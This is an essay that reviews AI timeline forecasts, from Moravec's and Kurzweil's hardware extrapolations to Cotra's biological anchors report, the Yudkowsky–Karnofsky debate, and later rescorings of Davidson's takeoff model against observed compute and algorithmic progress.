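| When he made the forecast | Operations a second | Machine | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | a million linked microprocessors, for a few billion dollars | about 1984 |
| End of the 1970s | 1 trillion | a supercomputer, if people tried as hard as the weapons laboratories did | about 2000 |
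| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* (1988) | 10 trillion | a $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for *Robot* (1998) | 100 trillion | a $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

In 24 years, Moravec moved his forecast 46 years later. Most of that delay has a more innocent explanation than a deadline that slips whenever it comes near. He gave up hope that anyone would pay for AI early, and he twice raised his estimate of the brain's computing power, but he hardly changed his mind about how fast computers improve. His first forecast assumed that somebody would spend billions, and his last assumed a buyer with $1,000. His 1974 chart showed the cost of a transistor falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, getting from $3 billion to $1,000 takes 32 years, and raising the requirement from 1 trillion operations to 100 trillion takes another 10. Adding 42 years to 1984 gives 2026, close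 to his final date of 2030.

Nobody can score the first two forecasts, because they depended on an effort that nobody made.

Moravec's 1988 hardware forecast did very well. By 2020, $10,000 bought a chip that did up to 100 trillion operations a second, ten times what he had specified. Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, says Moravec's book predicted supercomputers of 10 trillion operations a second by about 2010. Both descriptions of the forecast can be right, since expensive machines reach a given speed before cheap ones do. Yudkowsky says that supercomputers reached this speed in 2008, but Moravec was already writing about several that had done so in April 2004. Virginia Tech had built one of them from 1,100 Macintoshes for about $6 million.

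Moravec's 1998 forecast is nearly on schedule too. He expected cheap machines to have the necessary hardware in the 2020s. The gaming card in Byrnes's estimate does 83 trillion operations a second, and a computer built around one costs a few thousand dollars, compared with Moravec's $1,000, which is about $2,000 today after inflation. But the card reaches that speed only on dense arithmetic, and it has about 4,000 times less memory than Moravec called for.

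The forecast of AI did much worse. According to Yudkowsky, *Mind Children* projected human-level AI for around 2010. By then people had owned computers of the stated power for years, and none was nearly as intelligent as a person. Moravec remarked in 2004 that the supercomputers weren't available for robotics work. That is true, but if only a roboticist's own computer counts, the date when supercomputers reach the stated power can't tell us when AI will arrive.

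It is still unclear whether Moravec's last date will prove right. The best models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the leading ones, so a cheap machine can already do a good deal of what he had in mind. But it can't train such a model, because a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 38,000 years at 83 trillion operations a second. Moravec's forecast was for the computer that a robot would carry, but most of the computation turned out to be in training, before the robot is used.

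### Kurzweil, and 95 other dates

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who had worked on speech and text recognition, extended the same trends in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). He estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. He expected a machine that fast to cost a few thousand dollars by 2019, and computers to pass the Turing test by 2029.

Kurzweil's record so far is the reverse of Moravec's. The gaming card, released three years after his deadline, is about 240 times too slow, a gap that would take about 16 years to close if speed doubled every two years. His date for human-level AI, 2029, hasn't arrived yet and no longer looks silly. If machines do reach human level by then, they'll have done so without the cheap hardware he expected to make it possible.

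The same book contained predictions for 2009, which Armstrong and colleagues broke into 172 statements. Nine volunteers judged them, counting a statement as true if it had come true by 2011. Of their 531 judgments, 42% were "true" or "weakly true" and 46% "false" or "weakly false", and the volunteers couldn't classify the rest. Armstrong and colleagues thought 42% impressive because many of the statements were quite specific. In his own reviews, Kurzweil scored himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that his trend lines deserved more attention than his judgment, since he marked himself too generously to learn much from his mistakes.

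A collection of 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012 includes 95 that gave a date. More than a third of those 95 put AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern as those still open. Experts disagreed with one another about as widely as non-experts did. Leaving out dates after 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts.

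One reason for such poor results is that AI forecasters get almost no feedback. A weather forecaster learns the next day whether a forecast was right, but someone who predicts AI in 20 years may make only two or three such forecasts in a career, and may never find out which assumption was wrong.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend that forecasters make predictions that could turn out to be false. A prediction of an "Omega point" in 2040, for example, can't be tested until someone defines the term. They also recommend making hidden assumptions explicit, breaking the problem into parts, and connecting the distant forecast to something people can check soon.

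They most wanted to expose the assumption that AI needs only what they call *grind*, meaning hard work and resources that are sure to succeed in the end. Grind is fairly predictable, unlike *insight*. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, and they asked how anyone would predict when it would be solved. Alpöge and Claude have now solved it, with a model that took an enormous amount of grind to train. That weakens the distinction, because enough computing seems to produce some kinds of insight. But insight is still hard to date, since nobody looking at a graph of computing power in 2014 would have known to expect the proof in 2026.

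### Cotra's six anchors

By these standards, the best of these forecasts is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy. Cotra asked when some project would be able to afford to train *transformative AI* (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She divided the question into four parts: how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, how fast methods would improve, how fast computing would get cheaper, and how much someone would spend.

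For the first part, she started with Carlsmith's central estimate that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and multiplied it by ten, because she judged that the neural networks of 2020 were somewhat less efficient than brains. A transformative model would then need 10¹⁶ FLOP per *subjective second*, the amount of thinking a person does in one second.

Next she worked out how many parameters such a model would have. Common networks do 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter per input. She thought 0.1 to 10 inputs a second would be enough, partly because people speak and read only a few words a second. Multiplying the two ranges gives 0.1 to 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. She settled on about 30, implying 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses.

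The training compute is then

training FLOP = *F* × *H* × *KP*^α,

where *F* is the 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second, *P* is the number of parameters, and *KP*^α is the number of examples the model must learn from. She took α to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples. *H* is the *horizon*, the length of experience that the model needs before it can tell whether it did well. Someone who plays a slot machine finds out in a second, while someone who starts a company may wait ten years.

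A reader of her later update, Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, quotes the median number of examples in the report as 22 trillion. With that number the formula gives these results:

| Horizon | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| 1 minute | 1.3 × 10³¹ FLOP |
| 1 hour | 8 × 10³² FLOP |
| 1 year | 7 × 10³⁶ FLOP |

Cotra called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. A model that answers customer calls might need a horizon of a few minutes at most, and probably much less, because most of what it must learn is how to write sensible English. Other abilities might take years to show their value, as they did when natural selection shaped them.

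She also considered three estimates that don't rely on the size of present networks. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, gives round figures for all six estimates and the weight she put on each.

| Anchor | Training compute with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| A human childhood: 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds | 10²⁴ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10³⁰ FLOP | 20% |
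| Neural network, medium horizon | 10³³ FLOP | 30% |
| A model with as many parameters as the genome has bytes, and a long horizon | 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁶ FLOP | 15% |
| All the nervous activity in the history of evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |

(Her own medians for the three neural-network anchors run a little higher, from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸.)

The evolution figure is 10¹⁶ seconds multiplied by 10²⁰ animals and by 10⁵ FLOP per second for each animal. Nearly all those animals are tiny worms called nematodes. Cotra's weights for the anchors add up to 90%. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors*, she kept the other 10% for the possibility that AI needs more computing power than any of the anchors suggests.

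In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP, so a run of 10³³ FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra expected computing prices to halve every two and a half years and better methods to halve the compute needed every two or three. By 2040 both would have halved about eight times, cutting the cost of the run to about $150 billion. She thought spending on the largest run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years, passing $100 billion by 2040. On these round figures, the middle anchor becomes affordable in about 2040.

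Her full calculation gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and nearly 80% by 2100. The median is later than 2040 partly because her compute figures are higher than the round ones, and partly because she gave weight to the long-horizon and evolution hypotheses and to the possibility that none of the hypotheses is right.

### The brain's 20 watts

Yudkowsky thought Cotra had repeated Moravec's mistake. His essay is mostly an imaginary conversation that begins in 1988, with Moravec presenting his book. Yudkowsky tells him that the date of AI depends on three things: how much computing power is available, how much people know about thinking, and how much computing power AI takes *for people who know that much*. Moravec had a good graph of the first. Yudkowsky says "we know almost nothing" about the third, and that ignorance of any one of the three ruins the forecast.

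He illustrates the point with electricity. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use power so differently that an engineer can't infer a computer's consumption from the brain's. He thinks the same goes for operations per second. A neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so anything a person perceives at a glance can involve only about 100 steps in a row, and the brain makes up for this by having very many cells work at once. A spreadsheet running on a processor that slow might need a billion cores, but that would be because the processor is slow, not because adding up columns inherently takes that much computing power.

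Alexander gives a sillier version, in which a Victorian scientist wonders when people will travel through space. He notices that the moon already does, so he measures it and uses the growth in the size of ships to calculate when somebody will launch a ship as big as the moon.

The comparison is a little unfair to Cotra, because size doesn't make a ship fly, whereas computation does seem to make a network intelligent. But the logic of the objection is sound, because the brain, like Carlsmith's old bridge, shows only what is enough for one design, and engineers are going to use a different one.

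Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, accepted much of this but replied in Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that it missed the purpose of the report. Cotra had worked out when one very expensive route to AI would become affordable, and AI would come sooner if somebody found a cheaper route first. He therefore treated her date as a soft upper limit, which holds even if AI comes from methods that nobody has thought of yet. He didn't mind the comparison with Moravec either. Karnofsky, whose own median when he replied was about 2060, thought a date of 2010 to 2020 was closer to the truth than the view of most people in 1988, who thought AI too remote to be worth dating.

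Yudkowsky answered that an upper limit holds only if the compute-heavy route leads to AI at all, which he doubted. He mostly suspected that a GPT model scaled up to the size of a brain would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". He wrote that it might behave as GPT-4 would, but not much better.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagree here about what will happen, which is rare in this subject, and the evidence so far favors Karnofsky. Descendants of GPT-3 have become much more capable than GPT-4, and the loss of OpenAI's models was still falling in 2026, faster than before. Yudkowsky can fairly reply that he meant the exact GPT design with the training methods of the time, and that developers have since added reinforcement learning and long reasoning. Nobody has settled the question by training a model with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters.

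If 2052 is only a limit, as Karnofsky reads it, then AI arriving in 2030 or even 2025 wouldn't count against the forecast. Only a very late arrival would. Cotra considered this reading but didn't fully adopt it. She thought that routes needing less computing power made her dates too late and that other obstacles, such as a lack of suitable data, made them too early, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate. On that reading, AI around 2030 would mean the forecast was off by about twenty years, and people have since scored it that way.

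### The scoring of 2025 and 2026

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a revision of Cotra's forecast, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*. Cotra's forecast treats AI as arriving all at once, whereas Davidson's has AI do a growing share of all cognitive work until it can do all of it as well as a professional. In his central estimate, effective compute has to grow 100-fold to take AI from 1% of tasks to 20%, and another 10,000-fold to reach 100%. The step from 20% to 100% takes only about three years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, because AI attracts more money and helps to improve chips and algorithms along the way. Davidson's median was around 2040, or 2043 by Alexander's account.

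In *Takeoff speeds update* (2025), John Crox checked Davidson's inputs against what had happened. In the original model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data showed about 12-fold. Alexander's review of both forecasts, *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), gives different figures for the same gap, with 3.6-fold growth expected and 10.7-fold observed.

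According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they didn't account for developers running each training job for longer. Their most serious mistake was about algorithms, which they expected to become 30% more efficient each year, when the real figure was about 200%. On a logarithmic scale, that mistake accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between forecast and actual growth. By coincidence, physical compute alone grew 3.6-fold a year, the same growth they had expected from chips, spending and algorithms combined.

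Alexander describes the distance to be covered as twelve factors of ten. At 3.6-fold a year that takes

12 ÷ log₁₀ 3.6 = 22 years,

and at 10.7-fold it takes

12 ÷ log₁₀ 10.7 = 12 years.

Counting from 2020, AI arrives in 2032 instead of 2042. Crox's pair of figures gives a bigger difference, 11 years instead of 30.

Cotra's mistake is understandable. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part, and relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's result for AlexNet. She assumed slower progress than they had found, because many researchers had been working directly on that one narrow test and nobody could yet practise on transformative AI. Had she used their figure unchanged, the total would have grown about 4.7-fold a year and the twelve factors of ten would have taken 18 years. Her adjustment therefore explains about four years of the error, and the evidence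 available in 2020 explains the rest. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three later estimates for language models, in all of which the compute needed halves every six to eight months.

Several people doubted Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress early on. The blogger nostalgebraist complained that she had spent her time on the wrong parts of the problem, and mentioned algorithms as an example. A reader of her 2022 update asked whether efficiency was now doubling every year. Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, reran her model with his preferred inputs and got a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He also objected that she had given single values to quantities she should have treated as uncertain, such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Using ranges would have shown how much the forecast depended on those quantities.

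Alexander had changed her inputs in his earlier article. He altered the weights, cut the share of national income that anyone would spend on AI to a tenth, slowed the fall in computing prices and assumed faster progress in algorithms. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But he had made them all at once, though some pushed the date later and others earlier, and he had not tried a rate of progress as fast as the real one.

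### Whether the method survived

Alexander thinks the episode counts in the method's favor. He writes that with the right growth rates, Davidson's model gives 2030, which "matches the current vibes".

Crox moved his forecast for full automation from 2040 to 2030 or earlier by using new growth rates and cutting the compute threshold from 10³⁶ FLOP to 2 × 10³². The new growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034, and the lower threshold alone would have moved it to 2032. To set that threshold, he estimated that the leading models of late 2024 had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP and could do about 2.5% of the work in AI research, then applied Davidson's rule for how much more compute would take them to 100%. He admits that the 2.5% is hard to justify.

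Crox set the new threshold by extrapolating from what existing models could do, without using estimates based on the brain. Crox kept the part of Cotra's method that combines chips, money and methods into one quantity and tracks its growth, but dropped the biological anchors, which gave the method its name and most of its length, to try to date AI accurately.

There was already reason to doubt them. In a comment that Alexander reprinted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph looked at how Cotra had judged the efficiency of 2020's networks against the brain's. Her comparisons included dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Her forecast started from "the methods of 2020", so it needed some measurement of those methods, but these comparisons have hardly anything to do with them and would have given much the same answer in 2000 or 2040. If she had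 made the estimate in 2000 and then applied her own rate of progress, the compute needed with 2020's methods would have come out about 256 times lower than the figure she used.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects to Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, leaving a sensible one in the middle. It compares this to an economist who gives a 10% chance to the Second Coming and 10% to the arrival of aliens, then tells the prime minister that the two cancel out, which would not be reassuring. The essay also argues that AI sped up because models began to reason at length before answering, a change that Cotra's framework doesn't include. By the estimates it cites, training GPT-5 took only about two and a half times as much compute as training GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation had taken about a hundred times as much as the one before. One commenter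 replied that such reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, so it can't replace growth in training for long. Alexander had considered the change and thought it too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude.

Another commenter on Astral Codex Ten suspected that Cotra had chosen the date before the inputs. If she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress, she might have adjusted something else until the answer looked reasonable again. Alexander replied that she had had little freedom, since only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040 through about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. So she could have justified an earlier date in 2020. The model allowed a wide choice of dates, which is a weakness whatever her motives were. This doesn't show that she adjusted the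 inputs to reach a particular date, though that would be hard to rule out.

I think "rescued" is the fairer word. People already knew what answer they wanted when they corrected the model, and 2030 matches forecasters' current expectations rather than anything that has happened.

The record shows that forecasters can predict spending and chip prices fairly well five years ahead but were bad at predicting software. It is also strong evidence against the lowest anchor. The next table starts from GPT-3, which took about 10²³ FLOP to train in 2020, and gives the year in which effective compute reaches each anchor.

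| Anchor | At the expected 3.6-fold a year | At the observed 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| Human childhood, 10²⁴ | 2022 | 2021 |
| Short horizon, 10³⁰ | 2033 | 2027 |
| Medium horizon or genome, 10³³ | 2038 | 2030 |
| Long horizon, 10³⁶ | 2044 | 2033 |
| Evolution, 10⁴¹ | 2053 | 2038 |

Developers passed the childhood anchor years ago without producing transformative AI, as Cotra expected when she gave that anchor a probability of only 5%. They are about to reach the next one. If effective compute keeps growing at this rate and AI still can't do most people's work in 2034, four of the remaining five anchors will have failed. A defender of the claim could then appeal only to the evolution anchor, or to the 10% probability Cotra gave to none of the anchors being right.

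Success would be harder to interpret. The anchors are so spread out that, at the present rate, AI arriving in any year between 2021 and 2038 would be within three years of one of them. Somebody could say that the short-horizon anchor had been right, or the genome anchor. To learn anything from the date, people would have to judge the forecast by the weights Cotra gave the anchors in 2020.

Some forecasters now follow Armstrong's advice and make predictions that can be checked sooner. Crox wrote down what he expected at the end of each year, and for 2027 he expected models that surpass people at nearly every mental task taking less than a week. By November 2026, leading models had reached software tasks of about that length, though they were still poor at designing tests of AI. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* is a review of the scenario *AI 2027* by its own forecasters, who put their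 predictions for 2025 in a public spreadsheet. It found that progress had been slower than in the scenario, and that the scenario's final stage would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030 if that pace continued. A related model, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), still derives a date from effective compute, but takes its threshold from METR's time horizons, which anyone can check against the next AI model.
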